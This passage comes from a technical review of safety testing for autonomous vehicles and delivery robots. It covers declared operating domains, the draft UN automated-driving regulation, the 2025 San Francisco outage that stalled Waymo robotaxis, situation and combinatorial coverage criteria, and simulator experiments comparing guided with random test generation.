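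This is sensible, because a machine can react faster than a person, but it gives "preventable" two thresholds in one regulation, so a tester has to say which threshold a verdict uses. Either threshold can be set only because a motorway cut-in can be described by a few quantities, mainly speeds, a gap and a sideways movement, and nobody has a comparable formula for a robot among schoolchildren.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

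A newer UN text covers automated driving in general and takes a different approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the UN's vehicle standards forum, adopted it on 24 June 2026. The text consists of two parallel documents. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then goes through its own process to incorporate all or part of the global regulation.

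The vote did not bring the UN Regulation into force. The United Nations (2026) notified the contracting parties of draft Regulation No. 185, with the number still in brackets, on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. In early October 2026, almost four months of that period remained.

The draft global text sets broad requirements inside the domain. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, manufacturers must describe the domain, including its geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting and other road users. The system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, must not cause a collision by its driving behaviour, and must aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. The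 co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on safety management, in-service monitoring and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would therefore have to argue which cut-in collisions are preventable, whereas Regulation 157 supplies a formula for this.

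According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on European requirements, an automated driving system must be able to recognise the limits of its operating domain by itself and handle every reasonably foreseeable traffic scenario within them. A European Commission proposal for the guidance to the UN Regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors check this by running their own confirmatory tests inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it.

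After leaving the domain, the vehicle must fall back to what the drafters call a mitigated risk condition. Some systems may first ask a person on board to take over, while others have to manage without one. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering association SAE, proposes wording that would require both kinds to aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules after an exit. This is very close to requirement R for the delivery robot, but usefully adds that the stopping place must be safe.

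The delegates are still working on the explanatory guidance, and their working party discussed a revised version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records an earlier amendment to the part on operation outside the domain, which replaced "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The new wording better fits a car caught in fog, which has left its domain without breaking any rule. The drafting group has postponed two subjects that the original texts do not address. One is a common taxonomy for describing domains, so two manufacturers may for now describe the same street in different terms. The other is remote assistance, in which a person in a control room helps a vehicle when its software cannot determine what to do.

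### The San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance was the weak point on Saturday, 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, that driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, froze in the middle of rides and disrupted traffic. Videos showed several of them stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

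The company published its own explanation a few days later. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but occasionally ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests spiked and created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

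| Condition | Inside the domain? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One dark traffic light | Yes, Waymo designed the cars for it | More than 7,000 crossed |
| A car unsure whether to go | Yes, confirmation requests were part of the procedure | Some answers came late |
| Dark lights across much of the city | Unclear, since Waymo names no limit and the procedure had worked in smaller outages | Backlog, stationary cars, congestion |
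| City officials urging people to stay off the streets | Treated as a reason to stop operating | Waymo paused the service and had the cars pull over |

Most of what happened was inside the domain if each car is judged separately, but the capacity to answer requests, which all the cars shared, seems to have failed. This can happen suddenly. In a hypothetical control room, twenty operators who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, no car waits long. At 50, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after an hour a car that asks for help is behind 600 others and waits a quarter of an hour, even if nothing at its own junction has changed.

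An operating domain in the style of ISO 34503 could easily miss this. It describes the surroundings of one vehicle, and although it has an attribute for the radio connection, a good connection doesn't help much when the control room is overloaded. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would have passed, even if repeated 7,000 times on different days. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such gridlock may be hard to clear if the company treats each vehicle independently.

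The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could handle a dark signal, but they are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Waymo does not say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, and it is an interested party. It does agree with the press on the main point, that stationary cars made the traffic worse.

The event also exposes a weakness in R. A car that stops in the middle of the street, touches nobody and calls for help has met a requirement to reach a safe state if "safe" only refers to collisions, but that isn't good enough if an ambulance is behind it. The draft UN Regulation prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic, and R could reasonably include the same requirement. The delivery robot's R is also weak because it ends with a call to an operator, and one heavy snowfall could make every robot in the city call at once.

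Waymo responded by changing its cars more than their operating domain. It announced better emergency procedures and an update that gives the cars information about regional outages so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted regulators to go further and require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could combine failed traffic lights with damaged roads and a failed phone network. Declaring earthquakes outside the domain would not prevent Waymo's cars from being on the road when one began.

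### What a declaration can and cannot settle

The strongest argument for a declared domain is that it assigns responsibility. If the delivery robot runs into somebody in 4 cm of fresh snow, the company cannot blame abnormal weather, because it promised that the robot would operate in up to 5 cm. If an operator sends the robot out in 10 cm, the operator is at least partly at fault. The tester also knows before the run whether S or R applies, so nobody can choose the standard after seeing the result.

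A domain also makes testing finite, but the number of possible tests can still be very large. Twenty attributes, each tested at a low, a middle and a high value, give 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Testers need a coverage criterion to choose among them, but the domain at least defines the set they are choosing from.

However, the manufacturer writes the domain and has an incentive to leave out conditions its system handles badly. A company could exclude snow, leaves, crowds and dusk, and its robot would then pass nearly every conformity test. This is the same circular reasoning as in the Mana experiments, but based on a legal document instead of the robot's results. Customers limit the temptation somewhat, since they have little use for a robot that works in so few conditions. Regulators can limit it by testing outside the domain and asking how often vehicles leave it in service.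 They would have to word such rules carefully. Under SAE's proposed guidance on in-service reporting, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, a performance problem counts as an unreasonable safety risk only if it poses that risk within the declared domain. A manufacturer could therefore reduce the range of problems that count by narrowing its domain.

Detection is the harder problem, because a robot cannot stay within a declared limit if it cannot tell when it has reached it. Black ice looks like wet pavement in a camera image. A laser scanner measures the top of the snow, so the robot can calculate the depth only if its map includes the height of the ground underneath. Software that learned from examples may also have undeclared limits set by its training data.

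Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that the delivery robot is outside its domain in 1% of its driving minutes, and that a detector catches 95% of these but raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 10,000 minutes, the robot is outside its domain for 100. The detector catches 95 of these and misses five. It also raises 198 false alarms, about two thirds of its 293 alarms. The company will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, so that the robot delivers more parcels and its operators handle fewer alarms, but the detector would then miss more exits from the domain.

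For this reason, a tester should not tell the robot that a test lies outside its domain. If the tester puts the robot on ice without telling it, the run shows whether it detects that it has left its domain and whether it hurts anyone before then. A robot that crosses the ice at 1 km/h without detecting the change may satisfy the safety part of R because it drove slowly, but the same failure to detect could cause an accident on a slope.

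## What counts as covering the situations a robot may meet?

Testers need a coverage criterion to choose among the many conditions in a declared domain. Tahir and Alexander (2020) point out in their research review, *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, that it also helps testers decide when to stop. Established criteria mostly count parts of the software or items in a requirements document. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed counting the external situations in which testers have tried the robot. *A Concept for Testing Robustness and Safety of the Context-Aware Behaviour* (Micskei, Szatmári and colleagues, 2012) had anticipated this idea by proposing to compute coverage from a model of the robot's surroundings. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae also discuss what a situation coverage percentage can justify.

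### A courier robot in the snow

Alexander and colleagues tell the story of a courier robot driving along a fast city road on a cold day, watching for ice. Two cars crash ahead of it, and it calculates that it can leave the road and stop on the grass just short of a group of children, one of whom has been carrying a sledge. But the grass is covered in snow, and when the robot locks its wheels, it keeps sliding towards the children.

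The company could have reached full coverage by three common criteria without testing this robot in snow. The first criterion is code coverage. If the driving software has one branch each for dry, wet and icy roads, then three tests, one in each condition, execute every line. Because no line deals with snow, the testers would find no unexecuted line to alert them to the gap. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) argue more generally that even full code coverage may miss faults tied to rare inputs. Code coverage is even less informative for neural networks. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that their behaviour depends on connections formed from large amounts of data, not on written decisions that a test could exercise.

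Requirements coverage fails for a similar reason. If nobody wrote a requirement about snow, a tester can check every item in the document and still miss snow. The robot might also meet its detailed requirements during the accident. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a requirement that the robot must command maximum braking within 0.1 seconds of detecting a solid object that it would hit in 2 seconds. The courier could send this command in time and still slide into the children.

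To find such a mistake in the specification, a tester has to judge the run by something more basic, and Alexander and colleagues propose high-level safety requirements, such as never touching a person at more than a certain speed. Like the safety invariants described earlier, these requirements also apply in snow. If the robot fails to meet them there, the company can add the missing requirement to the specification or exclude snow from the domain.

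A set of test scenarios might include a drive along a main road in freezing weather and a crash between two cars ahead. A tester could run both to the end and find nothing wrong. In the story, the crash matters only because it pushes the robot onto a surface that neither scenario included. Alexander and colleagues expect companies to test fairly few scenarios, each narrowly, and expect much of the interesting behaviour to begin after the robot leaves the planned course.

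For situation coverage, the tester first lists what the robot can meet, including terrain, weather, other road users and missions. Somebody who lists types of terrain may well think of snow even if the programmers did not. Alexander and colleagues argue that testers are less likely to repeat the programmers' wrong assumptions because this method defines tests very indirectly. That is plausible, but a list of situations can omit snow just as a requirements document can, and testers need other methods to estimate what the list is missing.

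### Situation, scene and scenario

In *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues distinguish three terms that engineers had used inconsistently. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings that includes the fixed scenery, everything that can move, the state of each actor and observer, and the relationships between them. A situation is also a snapshot, but contains only what matters for choosing a behaviour at that moment, including the vehicle's goals. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, connected by actions and events.

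Their example is a car that approaches a junction while a bicycle rides in the same direction on a physically separate cycle lane. The bicycle is part of the situation if the car has to turn right across the cycle lane, but it may be irrelevant, and so not part of the situation, if the car is going straight on. The surroundings are the same in both cases, so a tester who compared only maps and positions could easily count them as one situation.

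This definition needs a small change before a tester can use it to measure coverage. For Ulbrich and colleagues, a situation always represents one actor's point of view, so if the courier robot takes the snow for ordinary grass, its situation contains no snow. Alexander and colleagues are interested in external situations, so the tester has to describe what is really there. This is easiest in a simulator, which holds a complete and correct description of its own world. Ulbrich and colleagues note that a description of a real scene is always incomplete and uncertain.

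They also distinguish two ways of testing. In an open-loop test, the tester presents a situation to the planning software and checks its response, which has no effect on what comes next. In a closed-loop test, the response changes the following scenes. An open-loop test could reveal the courier's problem only if somebody had thought to include snow-covered grass. In a closed-loop test on a wintry map, the robot might steer itself into that situation.

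A claim to have covered a scenario is ambiguous unless it includes the level of description. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) gives examples of three levels. In the functional scenario, a car drives on a straight road at high speed. In the logical scenario, its speed is between 10 and 20 metres per second, and in the concrete scenario it is exactly 15. A single run at 15 metres per second tests the functional scenario, but only one point in the logical one. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) uses a broader term, "scenario class", which can mean anything from heavy rain to a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. A left turn at such a junction in heavy rain would belong to both classes.

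### What to count, and when

A tester can look for situations at two scales, which Alexander and colleagues call macro and micro. At the macro scale, the tester checks the map and marks "tree" as covered if the map contains one. At the micro scale, the tester watches the run and marks "follows another vehicle at a fixed distance" as covered when the robot does this. Macro elements are easy to arrange, but a delivery robot could complete its trip on a map with forty schoolchildren without coming near any of them. Sometimes the tester can predict from the map what will happen. For example, if a parked car blocks the lane the robot needs, the robot will very probably have to overtake it.

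Coverage can be scored before a run or afterwards from its log. Before a run, a tester can tell only that the map contains a crossroads and that a lorry is somewhere on it. Afterwards, the tester can see from the log whether the robot met the lorry at the crossroads. Alexander and colleagues consider scoring from the log more powerful, but it takes more work because somebody has to write a program that recognises an interaction. They suggest counting one when the robot must act, for example by changing course, to avoid breaking a traffic rule towards the other road user, and they admit that this could be difficult to detect. Planning a run that will produce a particular interaction is also hard, because the tester controls only the starting conditions. They suggest using a search program that tries many starting conditions until one works.

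Scoring from the log makes coverage depend on the robot. If the robot breaks down at the first junction, nearly all the situations remain uncovered, even though the same map would have scored highly before the run. The lower score is more useful because the tester can see from it that most of the planned test never took place.

The tester must also decide whether all situations count equally. Suppose a list contains 60 situations, and 12 of them make up 90% of what the robot meets in service. Testing only these 12 gives 20% coverage if every situation has equal weight, and 90% if situations are weighted by frequency. The second figure is closer to an ordinary customer's experience, but the rare situations in which accidents may happen have almost no effect on it.

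Alexander and colleagues also suggest using probability as a cutoff, with testers attempting every situation whose estimated probability is at least, say, one in a million. They warn that some estimates will be wrong, so testers might have to go down to one in a hundred million to meet that target. The University of York's *Situation hyperspace* (2020) describes a third kind of weighting, in which situations that make the vehicle fail score higher so that a search program looks for similar ones. This is sensible for finding faults, but the total score no longer measures the share of situations covered.

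### The junction example

Alexander and colleagues give the example of a simulated self-driving car. Real roads can meet at any angle, but the example simplifies the map by allowing them to leave a junction only to the north, east, south or west. Each direction either has a road or doesn't, which gives 2^4 = 16 combinations. Excluding the one with no roads leaves 15 junction shapes: four dead ends, two straight roads, four bends, four T-junctions and a crossroads. In general, n directions give 2^n − 1 shapes. Alexander and colleagues would want at least 8 directions in real use, and possibly 16, which would give 255 or 65,535 shapes.

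They then add four types of road user (cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians), who all behave like competent adults. A tester can list the elements and tick each one when a run includes it. Suppose the testers make 15 runs, one at each junction shape. The car under test meets a lorry in one run, a bicycle in another, a pedestrian in a third, and another car in each of the remaining twelve.

| Criterion | Number of boxes | Coverage from these 15 runs |
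|---|---|---|
| Every junction shape | 15 | 100% |
| Every type of road user | 4 | 100% |
| Every shape and every type, counted separately | 15 + 4 = 19 | 100% |
| Every type of road user at every shape | 15 × 4 = 60 | 25% |

The version with 19 boxes grows slowly as the lists get longer, but Alexander and colleagues doubt that it is very useful. In the 15 runs above, the car under test meets a lorry at only one shape, and that shape might be a dead end.

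Even tests that cover all 60 boxes can miss some quite simple faults. In one of their hypothetical cases, the software ignores the length of other vehicles. A lorry comes from the north and turns left into the eastern road, while the car under test comes from the east and turns right into the northern road. Where traffic keeps left, their paths would not normally cross, so the car turns at the same time. But the lorry takes longer to clear the junction and its rear wheels swing out, so the two may collide.

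A tester can count a lorry at a crossroads as covered without coming close to this. If the lorry comes from the west and drives straight on, the car has to wait for it before turning right, which counts as an interaction but doesn't reveal the fault. The tester can choose equally harmless movements for the lorry at every other junction shape.

In another hypothetical case, the software assumes that all vehicles accelerate alike. A bicycle comes from the south and turns east. The car, coming from the east and turning north, starts its turn when the software predicts the bicycle will be gone, but the bicycle is slower than predicted and is still in the way. If the bicycle rides straight across in all the tests and the car waits, the tester ticks every bicycle box and misses this fault too. Once the car and pedestrian boxes are also filled in, coverage is 60 out of 60, but both faults are still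 in the software.

The obvious remedy is to include directions in the criterion. At a crossroads, the car and the other road user can arrive by different roads in 4 × 3 = 12 ways and, if neither turns back, leave in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, giving 108 combinations. A T-junction has 24 and a bend or straight road has 2. If each dead end counts once and pedestrians move like vehicles, the total is 220 combinations for each type of road user, or 880 boxes. Dividing the time between the two arrivals into five intervals would raise the number to 4,400, and the criterion would still leave out speed and the size of the junction.

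So a tester has to stop refining at some point. Alexander and colleagues want a criterion to be tractable, meaning that testers can calculate the percentage achieved and can reach 100% in practice. The first requirement rules out using the share of all faults found, because nobody knows how many faults there are, and the second rules out covering every possible map.

Testers can also keep the 60 boxes and run each one several times with random variations. Alexander and colleagues mention ten different runs per box as a possibility. Suppose one in a hundred runs in the lorry-at-crossroads box has the right directions and timing to trigger the fault. The probability that all ten runs miss it is then 0.99^10, or about 90%. A 95% chance of finding it would require 299 runs, or almost 18,000 if every box had the same number. The criterion still helps somewhat, because it makes testers combine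 a lorry with a crossroads, and the fault cannot appear without both.

### Combinations of many conditions

The junction example combines only two features. Suppose the testers of the delivery robot list ten conditions, such as surface, slope, light and crowding, and give each four values. The surface might be dry, wet, snowy or covered in leaves. This gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 full combinations, which would take about two years to test at one minute each.

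In combinatorial testing, the tester instead covers every combination of values for a few conditions at a time, usually starting with pairs. Ten conditions with four values each form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, such as leaves with a steep slope. That makes 45 × 16 = 720 combinations. Each test sets all ten conditions and covers 45 of them, so the tester needs at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests.

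Sixteen tests are too few. They would leave no room for repetition, so every pair of values from two different conditions would have to occur exactly once. Each value would then occur in four tests, once with each value of any other condition. Any given test would therefore share each of its ten values with three other tests. These would all have to be different tests, because a test that shared two values with the given one would repeat a pair. The tester would thus need 3 × 10 = 30 other tests, but there are only 15.

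*On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists the proven minimum number of tests in such sets, which mathematicians call covering arrays. With four values per condition, the minimum is 19 tests for six conditions and 21 for seven. Ten conditions also need at least 21, because a set that covers all pairs for ten conditions covers them for any seven of the ten. A known set of 26 tests covers all pairs for fifteen such conditions, so 26 are enough for ten.

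Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a NIST report, derive formulas for how much other test strategies cover. Applied to the ten conditions, they give these figures:

| Strategy | Number of tests | Pairs of values covered |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | 1 | 45 (6.25%) |
| Use every value once | 4 | 180 (25%) |
| Start from one standard test and change one condition at a time | 31 | 315 (43.75%) |
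| Cover every pair | between 21 and 26, if chosen well | 720 (100%) |

A tester who pushes each condition separately past its limit is changing one condition at a time. Here, this strategy takes more tests than covering every pair of conditions, and it misses more than half of the pairs. It does not necessarily find fewer faults, however. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of five programs with 128 seeded faults, in which it found as many faults as methods that cover all pairs, with fewer tests.

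Kuhn and colleagues developed their measures to analyse tests that engineers had already written for other reasons. Their worked example has four tests and four conditions, each either present or absent. For the delivery robot, the conditions could be rain, darkness, a slope and a crowd. The first test has none of these, the second has darkness and a slope, the third has rain and a crowd, and the fourth has darkness, a slope and a crowd. The conditions form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, which makes 24 combinations. The tests miss five of them, including rain in the dark and rain on a slope.

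The coverage of these four tests depends on the measure:

- They cover 19 of the 24 pairs of values, or 79%.
- They cover all four combinations of values for only two of the six pairs of conditions, or 33%.
- The worst-covered pair is darkness and slope, where they cover two of four combinations, or 50%.

A company could truthfully report any of these numbers as its pairwise coverage. The 79% figure is the most flattering, but the 50% figure is more useful to an engineer deciding where to add tests, because it points to the pairing of darkness and slope. In all four tests the robot is either on a slope in the dark or on level ground in the light, so if it failed on the slopes, nobody could tell whether the slope or the darkness was the cause.

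Existing tests can score fairly well on such measures. Kuhn and colleagues describe a spacecraft system with 82 variables and more than 7,000 tests, which engineers had written without trying to cover combinations. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests covered every combination of values. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft covered about 94% of two-way combinations, whereas a set of open-source tests for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, covered less than half. NIST (2022) is extending this work to autonomous systems, arguing that developers must be able to show that a test environment adequately covers real-world conditions.

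Covering all pairs does not guarantee covering larger combinations. A low sun, a school party and a half-closed pavement form a triple, and the ten conditions have 7,680 triples of values. When each condition has four values, any set of tests that covers all pairs also covers at least a quarter of the triples, according to a formula in Kuhn and colleagues' report. A set of 26 tests can't cover more than about 41% of them, because each test contains only 120. Covering every triple takes at least 4^3 = 64 tests, according to a survey by Colbourn. Combinations of four conditions need at least 256 tests, and combinations of six at least 4,096.

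NIST argues that testers rarely need to cover combinations of more than six factors, because research has found that all or nearly all failures involve six or fewer. For example, it attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. But the limit of six applies only to factors that the tester has identified. If the testers' model of the road had described trucks only by their length, they could have covered every combination in it without ever trying a white truck against a bright sky.

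Some combinations are also impossible, such as snow on the ground at 35 °C, and the tester has to remove these before coverage can reach 100%. A combination of values does not specify the order of events. The delivery robot might handle wet leaves well when it starts on them but badly when it reaches them at full speed. In a presentation on assured autonomy, Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak say that measures of test adequacy must include sequences of inputs as well as combinations.

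### The uniformity hypothesis

Every criterion in this section treats some different situations as equivalent. With 60 boxes, for example, a lorry at a crossroads is the same situation whichever way it turns. This assumes that the robot will behave the same way, or at least fail the same way, in all situations that share a box, which Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis.

As before, the boxes B₁ to Bₙ divide up the domain D. The hypothesis is that within each box, the requirement S either holds for every environment x or fails for every x. If this is true, and the robot behaves identically whenever a test is repeated, one passing run in each box proves that S holds everywhere in D. If the hypothesis is false, those runs prove only that the robot passed n times. Coverage is 100% in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the figure which one applies. If the software has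 the lorry fault, the hypothesis is false for the 60 boxes, because some runs in one of them end well and others end in a collision.

Alexander and colleagues therefore want a theory behind each criterion, and they suggest three possible grounds for that theory. The first is experience of what has caused trouble for similar systems. The delivery company could find in its records that its robots behave alike on all dry asphalt but differently on wet leaves, and draw its boxes accordingly. This is the easiest kind of evidence to collect, but it is weakest for a new kind of robot or a new use. Alexander and colleagues doubt that experience with existing systems will generalise well to autonomous robots.

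A theory could also rest on an abstract model of the robot. If the model includes a part that predicts how other vehicles move, their length, speed and acceleration should matter, while the colour of a lorry should affect only the part that detects it. A tester with such a model would have separated bicycles from cars by their acceleration and might have looked for the second junction fault. The argument depends on the model's accuracy, and a real robot may respond to something that the model leaves out.

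The remaining option is to refine a description of the environment step by step, from abstract to concrete. A tester could divide surfaces into bare and covered, then divide covered surfaces into those covered by water in some form and those covered by something else. Snow, ice and puddles would belong to the first group of covered surfaces, and leaves to the second. If every division has the form "A or not A", every surface belongs to some category. But this doesn't show that the robot treats all surfaces in a category alike, such as powder snow and packed snow, so a tester would still need experience or a model to decide where to stop dividing.

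Experiments can show that a coverage criterion is weak, for instance when tests that satisfy it miss seeded faults. Alexander and colleagues do not expect experiments alone to show that a criterion is good enough for safety-critical use. They also consider it unclear how much confidence coverage below 100% should give, since the untested situations may be the ones that matter.

Testers who aim only for a high coverage percentage can make it even less informative by assembling very easy runs that each tick one box. A test of a requirement can end once the tester has triggered the required behaviour and observed it for long enough, but no similar rule determines how demanding a run must be to count as covering a situation. Alexander and colleagues propose using other criteria to make each test thorough and situation coverage to check the whole set. They compare this with aviation software,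 where the standard DO-178C requires a demanding form of code coverage. They find the explicit rationale for trusting that measure "extremely flimsy", but accept its use because it is one part of a broader safety effort.

They reply to the objection as a whole that nobody who tests a robot can avoid the issue. A company that calls its tests adequate is claiming to have tried the robot in an adequate range of situations, even if it never wrote them down. This is a convincing argument for making the range explicit, but it doesn't show that any particular list of boxes is good. Tahir and Alexander found that many papers on testing self-driving cars do not name the coverage criterion they use, so readers have to infer it.

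Suppose the delivery company reports 10,000 km without a collision. A customer who treats this as evidence about next winter has to assume that next winter's trips will resemble the ones already made. If the company also publishes its list of situations, the customer can check that assumption, and might find that the robots covered 40 of those kilometres on snow and none downhill on wet leaves.

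## Does situation coverage find more faults than random testing?

Testers can use a situation coverage criterion to generate new tests or to measure tests they already have. Most experiments concern generation. Researchers run a guided program that targets situations not yet covered and another that picks situations at random, then compare how many seeded faults each one exposes. In three such comparisons on simulated cars, guided testing did about as well as random testing. A comparison on a simulated drone in October 2026 was far more favourable to guided testing, but its program chose situations for their estimated risk, not for coverage.

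### How far random testing gets

Suppose a criterion has 60 boxes, like the combinations of junction shape and road user described earlier, and a random generator produces each box with equal probability. When k boxes are still empty, a run fills one of them with probability k/60, so the tester waits 60/k runs on average for the next new box. Adding up these waits gives the average number of runs needed to fill every box:

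60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/60) ≈ 281.

A perfect guided generator needs 60 runs to fill every box. Much of the difference between this and random testing comes from the last few boxes. Random testing fills an average of 64% of the boxes after 60 runs and 95% after 180, but the last three boxes take another 110 runs.

Filling boxes faster helps only if the faults match the boxes. The next table gives the probability that 60 runs expose a fault at least once:

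| When the fault causes a failure | 60 random runs | One run in each box |
|---|---|---|
| In every run in one particular box | 64% | 100% |
| In half the runs in one particular box | 39% | 50% |
| In 1% of the runs in one particular box | 1% | 1% |
| In 10% of the runs in every box | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Guidance helps most in the top row, where the uniformity hypothesis is true. It makes almost no difference in the 1% row, which resembles the lorry fault, a fault that needs particular directions and timing. *From Particles to Perils* (2026), which proposes a way to generate hazardous driving scenarios, explains the benefit of even spacing geometrically. If failures form a strip or block in the space of possible tests, evenly spread tests are more likely to hit it than purely random ones.

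Real generators rarely produce all boxes equally often. If a box has a probability of 1 in 5,000, random testing needs 5,000 runs on average to reach it, and about 15,000 for a 95% chance of doing so. A program that can build the situation directly needs one run. Guidance can therefore save thousands of runs when a fault appears only in a rare box, but random testing will find faults that also appear in common boxes.

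### A simple car on generated maps

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) used MASON, a Java library for simulating many interacting agents. Each situation was a map of straight roads, T-junctions and dead ends, with parked and moving cars. The car under test had to find its way to a target without hitting anything, leaving the road or crossing the centre line without good reason.

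They defined the boxes by the distances from the car's start to the target, from the target to the junction before it, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Dividing each distance into six levels gave 216 boxes. Writing a program that builds a map for a chosen box is difficult, so theirs generated maps at random, discarded any whose box was already full, and simulated the rest. In each of five repetitions, it examined 20,000 maps and simulated about 170. The random method simulated every map it generated, averaging 218 in the same computing time.

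The researchers had written 20 faults and used seven of them. One of the seven halved the range at which the car looks for road markings. They ran each simulated map seven times, with a different fault each time.

| Average result | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes filled | about 170 (80%) | about 78 (36%) |
| Different faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
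| Maps that exposed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

The generator clearly produced some boxes more often than others. Its 218 random maps filled 78 boxes, but would have filled about 137 if all boxes had been equally likely. Even 20,000 maps left more than 40 boxes empty, so most of those boxes were either impossible or rarer than about 1 in 5,000. These were good conditions for guidance, but the seeded faults were not hidden in the rare boxes.

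More than half of the small advantage came from two faults that affect overtaking. Guided testing exposed each of these in 16 percentage points more of its runs than random testing did, and each of the other five in 3 to 6 points more. Hawkins and Alexander think this is because the criterion required some long trips, which give the car more chances to overtake. If so, a tester could perhaps get much of the same benefit by making the random maps larger.

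The car's own defects make the result harder to interpret. Around a third of runs included an accident even with no seeded fault. The program counted a seeded fault as found if its code ran during a trip with an accident, whether or not the fault had caused the accident. Over 170 maps, the program would almost certainly have counted even a harmless code change as a found fault at least once, so the score of seven out of seven cannot distinguish the methods. Longer trips also give the car's original defects more time to cause accidents, which may have raised the guided score.

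The researchers also generated guided test sets with coverage between 38% and 68% and looked for a relation between coverage and the percentage of runs that exposed a fault. The correlation was weak (r² = 0.17), with coverage accounting for about a sixth of the variation. However, the percentage of runs that expose a fault is not an ideal measure. If the last box filled in a set of 100 maps exposes a fault that no other map can, the percentage barely changes, even though the tester has learned something important.

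Hawkins and Alexander conclude that situation coverage probably has no significant benefit for simple research software like theirs. They expect it to do better on mature, complex systems, where the easily found faults have been removed and accidents are rare unless a fault has been seeded. This expectation is consistent with the arithmetic above, but they could not test it in their experiment.

### One junction in CARLA

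In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) moved to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic 3D images. Their car approached a T-junction, where it met one other vehicle. The car detected the other vehicle with a single camera and a neural network, and braked hard if the vehicle was too close.

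Each situation combined one of 12 pairs of routes through the junction with one of six levels for each of eight conditions, including fog, rain, standing water and road friction. The guided program counted how often it had used each route pair and each level, and made the less-used ones more likely in the next run.

The researchers seeded three faults by changing the settings of the car's detection software. They ran each method 100 times without a fault and 100 times with each fault. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, later repeated the experiment with less extreme values, which are in the last column:

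| Setting changed | Normal value | Value in 2021 | Failures, guided | Failures, random | Value in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30 | 30 | – |
| Confidence needed to accept a detection | 0.70 | 0.95 | 58 | 69 | 0.80 |
| Part of the image in which a vehicle counts as a hazard | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 51 | 54 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance at which the car brakes | 2.5 m | 1 m | 37 | 40 | 1.5 m |

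The researchers subtracted the 30 failures that occurred without a fault and attributed the rest to the fault. Random testing did slightly better for all three faults, but if both methods had the same true failure rate, a gap of 11 or more failures in 100 runs would occur by chance about one time in nine.

The design gave guidance little chance to help. There are 12 × 6⁸, or about 20 million, full combinations, and 100 runs cover hardly any of them. The guided program tracked only the 12 + 8 × 6 = 60 individual values, and each run uses nine of these. If a random generator picks all the values of a feature equally often, 100 runs will include all 60 with a probability above 99%. Random testing can therefore reach almost full coverage by the criterion the guided program used.

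Tahir and Alexander argue that guidance also makes the failure rate for each situation more reliable, because it spreads runs more evenly. In their random tests, some route pairs had a failure rate of 100%, which they attribute to the uneven distribution of runs. But 100 runs spread evenly over 12 route pairs give only about eight runs each. If the true failure rate is 30%, an estimate from eight runs has a typical error of 16 percentage points, which is better than the 26 points from three runs but still large. A developer who wants to know which left turn is dangerous would need many more runs with either method.

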